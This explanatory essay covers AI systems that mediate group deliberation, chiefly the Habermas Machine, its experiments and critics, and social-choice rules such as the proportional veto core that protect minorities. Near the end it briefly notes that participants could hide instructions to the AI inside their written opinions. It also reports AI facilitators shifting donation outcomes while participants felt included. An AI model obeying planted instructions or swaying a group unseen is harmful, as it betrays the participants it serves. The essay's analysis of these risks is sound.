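1. The machine wrote 16 candidate statements. A smaller language model, the reward model, scored how much each member would agree with each candidate, which gave the predicted rankings.
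2. A voting method called the Schulze rule combined the rankings and picked a winner.
3. The machine repeated these steps to produce several winners. The members rated and ranked them, and the same rule picked the group's initial statement from the real rankings.
4. Each member wrote a private critique of that statement. The machine used the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members ranked again.
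5. The members chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The 2024 article gives the number of candidates as 16. Tessler and colleagues mention 32 in their 2026 paper, but only as an example of how many such a system could write.

Training on earlier participants' rankings adjusted the reward model's scores, *r*, so that they would predict which of two statements, A or B, a person had ranked higher:

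$$P(\text{A above B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the scores are equal, the model gives each statement a 50 per cent chance. If A's score is higher by 1, it gives A a 73 per cent chance.

The Schulze rule compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others wins, and a further step deals with cases where no candidate does. One reason to choose this rule is that near-copies don't split the vote. Suppose two drafts in favour of votes at 16 are almost identical. Two supporters rank the first draft top, one supporter ranks the second top, and both opponents rank a third top. If only first choices counted, the first and third drafts would tie with two votes each. Under the Schulze rule, the first draft beats the third by three to two, because all three supporters prefer both of their own drafts to the third.

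According to the 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed more to the high endorsement than any other part of the system. The reward model also predicted people's preferences better than a much larger, newer model without special training for the task. The machine's success therefore came largely from predicting what people would approve of.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, with no round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

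They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when asked whether they personally agreed with the text. Some of this difference was due to length, which affected the ratings. The machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' 105. Endorsement of the machine's statements was still higher after the researchers adjusted for length.

The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator. Tessler and colleagues think its main advantage is practical. It wrote a statement in seconds, whereas the mediators took several minutes.

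A separate panel of 155 people, who had taken no part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The article's abstract describes the machine's statements as more "unbiased", which is true in the sense that they showed less of the writer's own opinion, but not in the sense that readers found them fairer to everyone.

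The critiques made a clearer difference. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher, so the content of the critiques helped.

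### Whether the groups became less divided

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A three-to-two split scores 20, and a four-to-one split scores 60.

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so a rise of eight equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

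In a comparison experiment with 75 other groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement. Agreement didn't change, which is good evidence that reading other people's views was not enough to increase it. But these participants never talked to each other, so the comparison can't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. The machine also may not have been essential, since an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won.

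Participants reported no change in their views in 60 per cent of rounds, and in 30 per cent they said they had moved closer to the group. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have found the statement a better version of what they already thought.

Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group. They may have found its reasons persuasive, or they may have gone along with a text that seemed to have everyone's support. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same reasons with and without the claim that they come from the group.

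### How much weight the minority received

The researchers used text embeddings to estimate how much influence each side had on a statement. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, 768 in this case, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, the researchers embedded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. They then measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along the line between the two embeddings.

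Suppose that in the group discussing the voting age, the three supporters' opinions average 0.8 on this scale and the two opponents' average −0.7. If the group statement is at 0.2, the minority's weight *w* is the solution to

$$0.2=(1-w)\times 0.8+w\times(-0.7),$$

which is 0.4. The opponents make up two fifths of the group and have two fifths of the weight. The researchers estimated a weight of this kind across many groups. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group, and their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, exactly in proportion. After the critiques it rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their numbers would justify. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority and drew objections from the minority, which the machine then accommodated.

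Participants' own positions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority can therefore have extra influence on the text and still lose supporters.

An opinion's place on the scale correlated only moderately (0.64) with its writer's stated position. The measure also can't distinguish a real compromise from an evasive text, so someone would have to read the text to tell which it is. For example, a statement that the group values young people's voices might land near the middle, at 0.05, which would give the two opponents a weight of 0.5 even if the text included none of their reasons.

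The list of candidates can also be unfair even if the election among them is fair. If all 16 drafts favour a voting age of 16, opponents can only influence which of those drafts wins. According to the 2026 paper, the machine did nothing to make its candidates diverse beyond avoiding exact repeats. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to solve this by making the writing process fair. Their system builds a single statement one word or part of a word at a time, looking ahead to favour the wording that best suits the least satisfied member. On automated measures, its statements did better for that member than the Habermas Machine's. Human participants have not yet rated them. A rule that protects the least satisfied member can also favour a vague text.

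### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that helps run citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and group agreement rose again.

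Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
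| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the increase could be due to chance.

On asylum, a minority position became a narrow majority in about an hour of discussion spread over three topics. One possible reason is that people across the country share values that careful thought brings out. Another is that the single language model that wrote every group's statements may have consistently favoured one side. The researchers tested for such a bias by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements favoured it. The link was positive but small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence against a large bias, but a test of this size could have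 missed a modest one.

The sessions also left out the stage in which a citizens' assembly normally hears from experts. Participants who endorsed a statement about prisons relied on whatever they already believed about reoffending, so their approval is poor evidence that the statement was true.

### What approval can hide

A high endorsement rating shows that people find a text acceptable. This is useful because a group that has to act together needs a text its members won't immediately disown. But people can rate a text highly for reasons that have little to do with its content.

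One reason could be that participants trusted the machine. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response to the experiments in which the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as how it ranked statements. A simple test would be to show people identical statements with different labels. In *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra also calls for research on whether people judge the same words differently when they come from a machine.

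The clearest evidence that approval can be misleading comes from another Google DeepMind team. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each round, three people privately said how they would split a budget between three charities, discussed it in a live text chat for five minutes, and then privately gave their final split. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the actual donations. One experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The other compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator, so its control groups had a live conversation, unlike those in the Habermas Machine experiments.

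Having an AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants consistently preferred it. The main reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this perception an "illusion of inclusion", because neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed participation becoming more equal.

The facilitators also changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. A measure of agreement can fail to detect such a change. If all three members give a charity 30 per cent without a facilitator and 35 per cent with one, they agree perfectly in both cases. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator influenced the result.

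These facilitators joined a live chat, whereas the Habermas Machine writes statements for people who never meet, so the effect may not be the same size there. The result still weakens one defence of the Habermas Machine. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point to surveys in which participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. Parisi's participants also felt good about the process, but their feelings did not reliably reflect what had happened in it.

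### Why larger groups may get vaguer statements

Tessler and colleagues warn that a system optimised for endorsement may write blander statements for larger groups. In a simplified example of why this could happen, a machine writes 16 specific drafts, and each person has a 50 per cent chance of accepting any one of them, independently of everyone else. It also writes one vague draft that 80 per cent of people would accept.

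In a group of five, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the specific drafts suits four or more members, and a 40 per cent chance that one suits all five, so the machine can usually find a specific text that does as well as the vague one. In a group of 500, a specific draft no longer matches the vague one by chance. The most popular of the 16 specific drafts will probably suit about 54 per cent, while the vague draft still suits about 80 per cent. A system that picks the text acceptable to the most people will therefore choose the vague one.

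A rule based on rankings gives some protection against vague drafts. If the 54 per cent who accept the specific draft also prefer it to the vague one, the specific draft wins a direct contest between the two. But the other 46 per cent then get a group statement they reject.

*Habermolt* offers some early evidence on this trade-off. It describes a public website where AI agents join discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents propose. The Schulze rule then uses these rankings to pick a winning statement. For ten of these discussions, the researchers compared the winner with statements produced in nine other ways. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the agents' users and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it. A score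 of 2 meant that the statement gave a general direction without specifics.

The Schulze winners were the most representative, but one judge gave them only 2.2 for practical use and the other gave them 1.5. When a single model wrote the statement and was told to be specific, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9. *Habermolt* explains that a text that suits everyone has to stay close to what they all share, whereas naming a deadline or a responsible body gives some people a reason to object.

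It is much less certain how much representativeness the specific statements lost. The researchers measured it by how often a judge thought a statement suited a user better than a standard AI summary did. With one judge, the Schulze winners scored 62 per cent and the specific statements 26 per cent. With the other, they scored 93 and 87 per cent. If the second judge is right, a group could have a far more useful text with almost no loss of representativeness. Only people's own ratings could show which judge was more accurate.

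Agents' approval is also a doubtful substitute for their users'. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Only 8 of 91 users had ever corrected an opinion written for them. Wide agreement among agents may partly reflect the tendencies of the language models behind them.

For large groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Each statement would draw on only ten texts, so people could check it against its sources.

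No one has tested whether this avoids blandness, and it creates a new risk for minorities. Suppose 300 of the thousand residents oppose votes at 16 and are spread evenly, three to a table. If each table's statement gives only the majority's position, all 100 statements will support the change, and the opponents' view will be missing after the first stage. Their view will be carried forward only if each table also reports its disagreement.

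### Critics and the 2026 reply

Several critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as necessary, so a discussion without an agreed text counts as a failure. A real discussion can succeed by showing that two positions are irreconcilable. He adds that Habermas himself called consensus unattainable in a 2022 article and held that any result must stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's similar objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion.

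Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that common ground can mean less than full agreement, such as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A statement can therefore report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They also describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise, change or reject.

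This answers part of the objection. The five people discussing the voting age could all endorse a statement saying that they all want more teaching about politics but are split three to two on votes at 16. But the machine will choose that statement only if it predicts that people will rank it highly. Its election also always produces a winner, even if every member dislikes all 16 candidate statements. A group that wants the option of ending without agreement needs an explicit rule for it, such as allowing members to reject every draft or setting a minimum rating that the winner must reach.

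The other main complaint is that participants never meet. Palomo Hernández notes that they only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They can't defend an opinion or question anyone else's, so in his view no deliberation takes place. Sætra asks whether the machine merely finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions untouched. In the voting-age group, for example, a phrase such as "when young people are ready" could satisfy both sides because each reads it differently, which a conversation might have quickly exposed.

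The 2026 paper accepts that private mediation may fail to build trust and empathy, and that this could make an agreed policy harder to put into practice. In defence of private mediation, it argues that people may be more honest when nobody they disagree with is watching. It also argues that people outside the room count. A face-to-face meeting may be better for the twenty who attend, but it gives nothing to the thousands who can't, many of whom could take part in a digital process.

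Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on the purpose of the discussion. Two neighbours in a long dispute over noise probably need to rebuild some trust, and a well-drafted text won't do that. Members of a national association who want to agree on the wording of a policy may never meet anyway. Even for them, high ratings show that they accepted the same text, not that they reasoned together. In the experiments, participants encountered one another's reasons only through the machine's summary, and nobody had to answer an objection.

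Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers set the agenda. They wrote 175 questions and had a language model generate 10,000 more, using some of the 175 as examples. They then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. He argues that this let an AI system and its designers decide what was open to debate. He acknowledges, however, that the machine would work equally well on questions that participants chose themselves, so a council could avoid the problem by asking residents what they want to discuss.

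A Policy Forum article by Nyhan and Titiunik in the same issue of Science makes a separate point in its title, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). However well people agree, someone with power has to act on the result. The assembly's support for fewer prisoners rose by 15 points, but no minister had promised to respond. Palomo Hernández raises a similar concern, noting that the machine has no link to the organisations that normally connect small discussions with wider politics.

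If someone did promise to act, people might behave differently. Tessler and colleagues concede that the machine treats opinions as honest, and that people who use it repeatedly could learn to manipulate it. A supporter of votes at 16 might ask for votes at 14, hoping for a compromise at 16. Because minority opinions gained weight after the critiques, an opponent might object to everything in the first draft, including the parts he likes. Researchers could measure the problem by paying some participants according to how close the final statement comes to the position they gave privately at the start. If those participants wrote more extreme opinions than the others and got statements closer to their private positions, a council would have reason to distrust high ratings from a process with real stakes.

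## Mathematical tests of fairness to minorities

In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities had somewhat more than proportional influence on the final statements. That was an average over many groups, so it does not guarantee that the minority in any particular group had proportional influence. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, look for rules that provably protect minorities in every group.

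The choice of rule matters a lot, as a small example shows. Ten people rate three statements about the voting age on a scale of 1 to 7. Statement A supports voting at 16 in all elections, B supports it in local elections only, and C supports a trial in a few areas. Six of the ten want the lower age and four don't.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of the six | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Rating from each of the four | 3 | 4 | 5 |
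| Average | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Lowest rating | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The average rating for A is (6 × 7 + 4 × 3) / 10, or 5.4. The same calculation gives (6 × 6 + 4 × 4) / 10, or 5.2, for B and 5.0 for C. A therefore has the highest average, and it also wins a majority vote because six of the ten people prefer it to both alternatives. C wins if the aim is the highest minimum rating, because nobody rates it below 5. None of these three rules picks B, although B is everyone's second choice.

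### From the average to the worst-off member

The average and the minimum are the two ends of a range. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, which could use any rule in that range. The rules are social welfare functions, formulas that turn individual ratings into one score for the group:

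$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>n</sub>* are the ratings from the *n* people, and α sets how much extra weight low ratings get. When α is 0, the formula is the plain average. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest rating. The formula is undefined when α is exactly 1, so the *n*th root of the product of the ratings replaces it. For the ten people, that root is 4.99 for A, 5.10 for B and 5.00 for C, so B wins, as it does for any α between about 0.65 and 2. A designer could therefore make any of the three statements win by choosing α.

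The choice of welfare rule made little difference in practice. Bakker and colleagues had the system write 16 candidate statements and pick the one with the highest predicted welfare, calculated as the average, product or minimum of members' predicted ratings. When participants rated the results, no rule reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was that statements picked by the average pleased the least satisfied member more than statements picked by the minimum, the rule meant to please that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that picking by the average already raises the lowest ratings. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the rule to matter.

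Leaving someone out of the input had a clearer effect. For some statements, the researchers silently withheld one or two members' opinions from the system. Those members agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, though they thought it just as well written.

All these formulas assume that a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another. Bakker and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity, and Tessler and colleagues call it questionable in their 2026 paper. Suppose the four opponents feel exactly as before and keep the same order of preference, but use more of the scale, rating A, B and C at 1, 3 and 5. The averages become 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0, and C now beats A only because four people used the scale differently.

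Rankings avoid this problem, which is one reason to prefer the Habermas Machine's later method of combining rankings. But its Schulze rule picks A, because A beats both other options six to four, and the result would be the same if the four opponents had not taken part.

### The proportional veto core

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test, the proportional veto core, that uses only rankings but still gives minorities power. Every coalition may rule out a share of the options proportional to its size, and the core is the set of options that remain. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the idea in 1981 and showed that at least one option always remains (*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, 2026).

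The four opponents are 40 per cent of the group. Forty per cent of three statements is 1.2, so they can rule out one, and they choose A. Sixty per cent of three is 1.8, so the six supporters can also rule out only one, and they choose C, which leaves B.

More exactly, a coalition *T* blocks a statement *a* if all its members prefer the same set of statements *S* to *a*, and

$$\frac{|S|}{m}>1-\frac{|T|}{n},$$

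where *m* is the number of statements and *n* the number of people. The core contains every statement that no coalition blocks.

- **A:** The four all prefer B and C, which make up 0.667 of the list. They need more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so they block A.
- **C:** The six all prefer A and B, again 0.667 of the list. They need more than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so they block C.
- **B:** The six prefer only A to B, which is 0.333 of the list, and they need more than 0.4. The four prefer only C, also 0.333, and they need more than 0.6. No coalition that includes people from both sides agrees on anything better, so B survives.

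*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger version of the core that doesn't require members of a coalition to prefer the same set of alternatives, so each member may have different ones in mind. Under this version, two people who rank three options in opposite orders veto all three. Each vetoes their own last choice, and together they veto the middle option because each likes something else better. The ordinary core avoids this by protecting minorities that agree on what would be better, but it may therefore do nothing for four opponents with four different objections.

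Protection is also coarse when the list is short. If one of the four changed sides, the remaining three would be entitled to rule out 0.9 of a statement, which rounds down to none. The seven could then block B and C, leaving only A. Longer lists help small minorities. With 16 candidate statements, one person in a group of five can rule out three.

Another drawback of the core is that it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Everyone in the example rates C at 5 out of 7, which many groups would consider a good result, but C is not in the core because six people prefer both alternatives. A group that mainly wants to avoid leaving anyone unhappy could reasonably choose C.

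### Applying the test to an endless list

A language model can keep writing new statements, so there may be no fixed list from which to calculate shares. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure shares by probability. If a model would write a certain kind of statement 30 per cent of the time, that kind has a share of 0.3.

The definition also includes a tolerance, ε, so that a coalition blocks a statement only if the share it prefers is greater than 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε. Without the tolerance, the core might be empty if the list of statements is endless, because for every statement there could be another that everyone likes slightly better. The smallest tolerance that lets a statement into the core is its critical ε, and a lower value means better common ground. In the example, the critical ε is 0 for B, 0.667 − 0.6 = 0.067 for A, and 0.667 − 0.4 = 0.267 for C. A tolerance of 0.1 would therefore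 let A into the core, and its four opponents could no longer block it.

To find a statement in the core, Chooi and colleagues draw a long list of statements from the model. They then pick people at random, one at a time, and each person deletes the remaining statement they like least, until one is left. With 300 statements, the list might contain about 100 copies each of A, B and C. Of the 299 deletions, supporters would make about 179, removing all the copies of C and then 79 of B. Opponents would make about 120, removing all the copies of A and then 20 of B, which would leave one copy of B.

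With a single copy of each statement and only two deletions, the method would be much less reliable, because people on the same side could make both deletions. B would win 48 per cent of the time, A 36 per cent and C 16 per cent.

Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements that must be drawn does not depend on the size of the population. It does grow as the tolerance ε shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/ε². At 95 per cent reliability, their formula requires about 10,800 statements for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 48,000 for a tolerance of 0.05. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. Nobody will read 10,800 statements to find the worst one, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the answers.

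### Majority rules and duplicate statements

Chooi and colleagues show that the Schulze rule can disadvantage minorities because it discounts duplicate statements. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. The rule in effect treats the 99 as one candidate, so the insult wins if 51 of 100 voters slightly prefer it.

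The neutral statements make up 0.99 of the list, so under the veto core, any two of the 100 voters who prefer them can block the insult, because 0.99 is greater than 1 − 0.02. The 51 voters who prefer the insult can't block the neutral statements, because the insult's share of the list is only 0.01. A majority rule that ignores duplicates doesn't take into account that the insult was a rare result, but a rule that counts duplicates gives an advantage to anyone who can add copies to the list.

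### Simulated votes

Chooi and colleagues simulated votes on six American political topics to see how often ordinary voting rules fail the test. For each vote, GPT-5-mini played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They applied each rule to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winner's critical ε for the full 100.

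| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |
| New statement from a model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0080 |
| New statement from a model shown the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0038 |

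The veto rule is designed to pick statements that pass this test, so it succeeds as expected. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, probably because a statement can be the favourite of one faction and near the bottom for everyone else. Schulze can ignore a minority completely, as it does with the four opponents, but its average violations in these simulations were about 1 per cent or less. The voting rules finished in the same order on data from real elections.

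Statements written by a language model came close to the core when the voters were politically mixed, but did much worse when all the voters were conservative. For conservative voters on abortion, statements from a model given only the topic had an average critical ε of 0.28 (lower is closer to the core), compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for the veto rule. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its figure to 0.11. The statements written without those descriptions seem to reflect a general idea of common ground that did not fit this group. A language model also simulated the voters, so real people might have ranked the statements differently.

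### Several statements instead of one

A group that doesn't have to act on a single text can avoid some of these conflicts. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a process that produces a small set of statements, each representing an equal number of people. For the ten people and two statements, each statement must represent five. The process first finds the statement that some five people rate most highly, which is A, with five supporters at 7. It then sets those five aside and picks the statement whose lowest rating among the other five is highest. Those five are one supporter of A and the four opponents, and the process picks C, which none of them rates below 5. The result is A and C, which leaves out B, the only statement in the veto core.

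The process satisfies a condition that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. A set of statements fails this condition if a group large enough to deserve its own statement, here five people, would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rates their assigned statement below it. The sixth supporter would prefer A to C, but one person is too few to make the set fail. Fish and colleagues count only each person's rating of their assigned statement, because adding up partial agreement across the whole set would favour vague, inoffensive texts.

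A later version of the paper reports a test of the process on the topic of abortion, run in August 2024. A hundred Americans described their views in detail, and GPT-4o produced five statements from these descriptions. A second sample of 100 rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest ratings. Of these 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a simpler method, asking GPT-4o for all five statements at once, so most of the success may have come from having five statements and a favourable matching. The more elaborate process left a group of five people with a shared complaint and the simpler method left a group of nine, both well short of the 20 needed to violate the condition.

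Representation is also harder to guarantee in large groups. Fish and colleagues prove that with 1,000 people and five statements, a model that can read only 160 people's views at a time can't guarantee representation, no matter how many queries it answers. But the proof relies on contrived patterns of opinion. If opinions vary along a limited number of dimensions, such as religious belief and attitudes to government, a random sample is enough.

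A set of statements can include one that each group likes and still include others that a group finds intolerable. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to sets of winners to keep such statements out. Even so, a set of statements is mainly useful for showing a legislature what people think, because a country can't have several different abortion laws at once.

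### Fairness in the writing of the text

Blair and Larson object that methods like these leave the writing unexamined. If a designer tells a model to be fair to everyone, nobody can see how it interprets the instruction or which parts of people's opinions it plays down. Blair and Larson therefore apply fairness rules to each word choice. They represent each member with a language model prompted with that member's opinion, and measure how well a text suits the member by how likely that model would have been to write it.

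Blair and Larson's mathematical guarantee is for a lottery over possible texts. A lottery is in what they call the ex-ante core if no coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it as it liked. In the example of the ten people, a statement's value to a person is the number of points it scores above that person's least favourite. A, B and C are then worth 2, 1 and 0 to each supporter, and 0, 1 and 2 to each opponent. Choosing B for certain gives each supporter 1, but the six supporters could put their 60 per cent of the probability on A and expect 1.2 each. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C gives each supporter an expected 1.2 and each opponent 0.8, and no coalition can improve on that. Blair and Larson find such lotteries by maximising the product of everyone's expected satisfaction.

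This is fair before the draw, but the group ends up with one text, and the four opponents will probably get A. The calculation is also practical only for a small number of possible texts. Blair and Larson demonstrated it on texts four steps long, with three choices at each step. For longer texts, they group words into blocks, which may exclude the statement everyone would have liked best.

The version that produces a single text aims for egalitarian welfare, the satisfaction of the least satisfied member, but it has no proof of fairness. The main automated measure on which it beat the Habermas Machine was close to what its search was trying to improve. In another test, GPT-4.1 ranked the results of six methods on behalf of each member, with lower ranks being better. For writing 50 complete texts and keeping the best, the worst rank from any member averaged 3.3, compared with 5.1 for the better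 of the two word-by-word searches and 5.4 for a version of the Habermas Machine. Choosing carefully among finished drafts may therefore work as well as searching word by word.

### Unequal predictions

All these guarantees assume that the system has identified people's preferences correctly. If it mistakes one of the four opponents for a supporter, the other three are too few to block A, and the core changes from B to A. If it instead mistakes one of the six supporters for an opponent, B still wins. The same error rate can therefore remove a minority's protection without harming the majority.

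Models predict some groups less accurately than others. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), all six models tested predicted political choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurately for college-educated people than for others. These were small models, several generations old. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested a newer model on predicting how different groups judge conversations. The model's errors generally grew as the groups became rarer or more narrowly defined.

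Telling the model more about a person's background may not improve its predictions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models' predictions with real people's judgements on three subjective tasks. When given no personal details, the models best matched White, college-educated people. Adding gender, age, race and education moved the predictions closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. A person's own written opinion is probably a better guide. Given detailed answers, Fish and colleagues' system put pairs of ratings in the right order 87 per cent of the time.

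Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove that if no prediction is wrong by more than a certain amount, the guarantee of representation weakens by at most twice that amount, plus an allowance for imperfect writing. If predictions on a seven-point scale are off by up to one point, a complaint worth two points could therefore go undetected. Letting participants check the results is safer. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Fish and colleagues would let participants vote on the final set alongside statements written by other participants, and would reject the set if the vote shows that a large enough group has a better alternative.

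### Control of the candidate list

The veto core measures power in shares of the list, so whoever controls the list controls how much power each group has. If the model writes a second, nearly identical version of A, the list has four statements. B and C are now only half of the list, less than the 0.6 that the four opponents need to block A. The two versions of A are the other half, more than the 0.4 that the six need to block B. The result moves from B to A without anyone changing their mind. Making C the only winner would take three extra copies of C.

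Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, since such models seem more politically moderate, or drawing participants at random and writing a statement from each one's perspective. The second method can fail, despite sounding neutral, if people write only their first choices. The list would then be 60 per cent A and 40 per cent C, with no B. The four opponents couldn't block A, and the majority would get everything it wanted.

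A list of candidate statements needs compromises as well as a fair mixture of opinions. In *Habermolt*, participants' own AI agents propose the candidates, each meant as a position the whole group could share. The organiser therefore doesn't control the list, though participants with more active agents could still propose most of it. An evaluator can test any system by adding near-copies of one side's statements and checking whether the winner changes.

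### Insincere ratings and rankings

People who understand a rule may try to exploit it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an expert panel that averages its estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the average by overstating their own. Among the ten people, two opponents can make C win by rating A at 1 and C at 7, which changes the averages to 5.0 for A, 5.2 for B and 5.4 for C. The highest-minimum rule is even easier to exploit, because one supporter can make A win by rating both B and C at 1.

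These tricks don't work against the veto core in the example. The six supporters can block C whatever the four opponents say, so the opponents can't do better than B. The supporters can't do better than B either, because the opponents can always block A.

Lying can help in other cases. Suppose two people are choosing among three drafts, and each can veto one. Both like the third least, but one prefers the first and the other prefers the second. If both are honest, they veto the third draft and the other two remain. The second person could instead pretend to like the first draft least and veto it. If her partner honestly vetoes the third, her favourite wins. But if both try this, they veto each other's favourites and end up with the draft they both like least. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* explains that, under broad conditions, no reasonable method can remove every opportunity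 to gain by misreporting.

AI systems add new opportunities for manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who rate statements to train a preference model may have reason to misreport their views. Their false ratings would then affect every group that uses the model. Fish and colleagues warn that a participant could hide instructions to the AI system in a written opinion. A final vote by the participants gives some protection against both.

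### Vetoes for unjust demands

A proportional veto gives a minority power according to its size, whether or not its cause is good. Suppose 38 of the 50 households in the village that relies on migrant fruit pickers now want to return the pickers' passports, and 12 want the farmers to keep them. With ten statements on the list, the 12 can rule out two, and they will reject the two that protect the pickers most firmly. Under the veto core, this group has the same power as a persecuted religious minority of the same size.

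The core lets the 12 rule out the strongest protections, which harms the pickers even though the 12 can't impose statements of their own. It would be better to exclude statements that violate basic rights before anyone votes. The minority could then influence the details of an acceptable agreement but not whether the farmers keep the passports. Deciding which statements to exclude requires a moral judgement that the mathematics can't supply.

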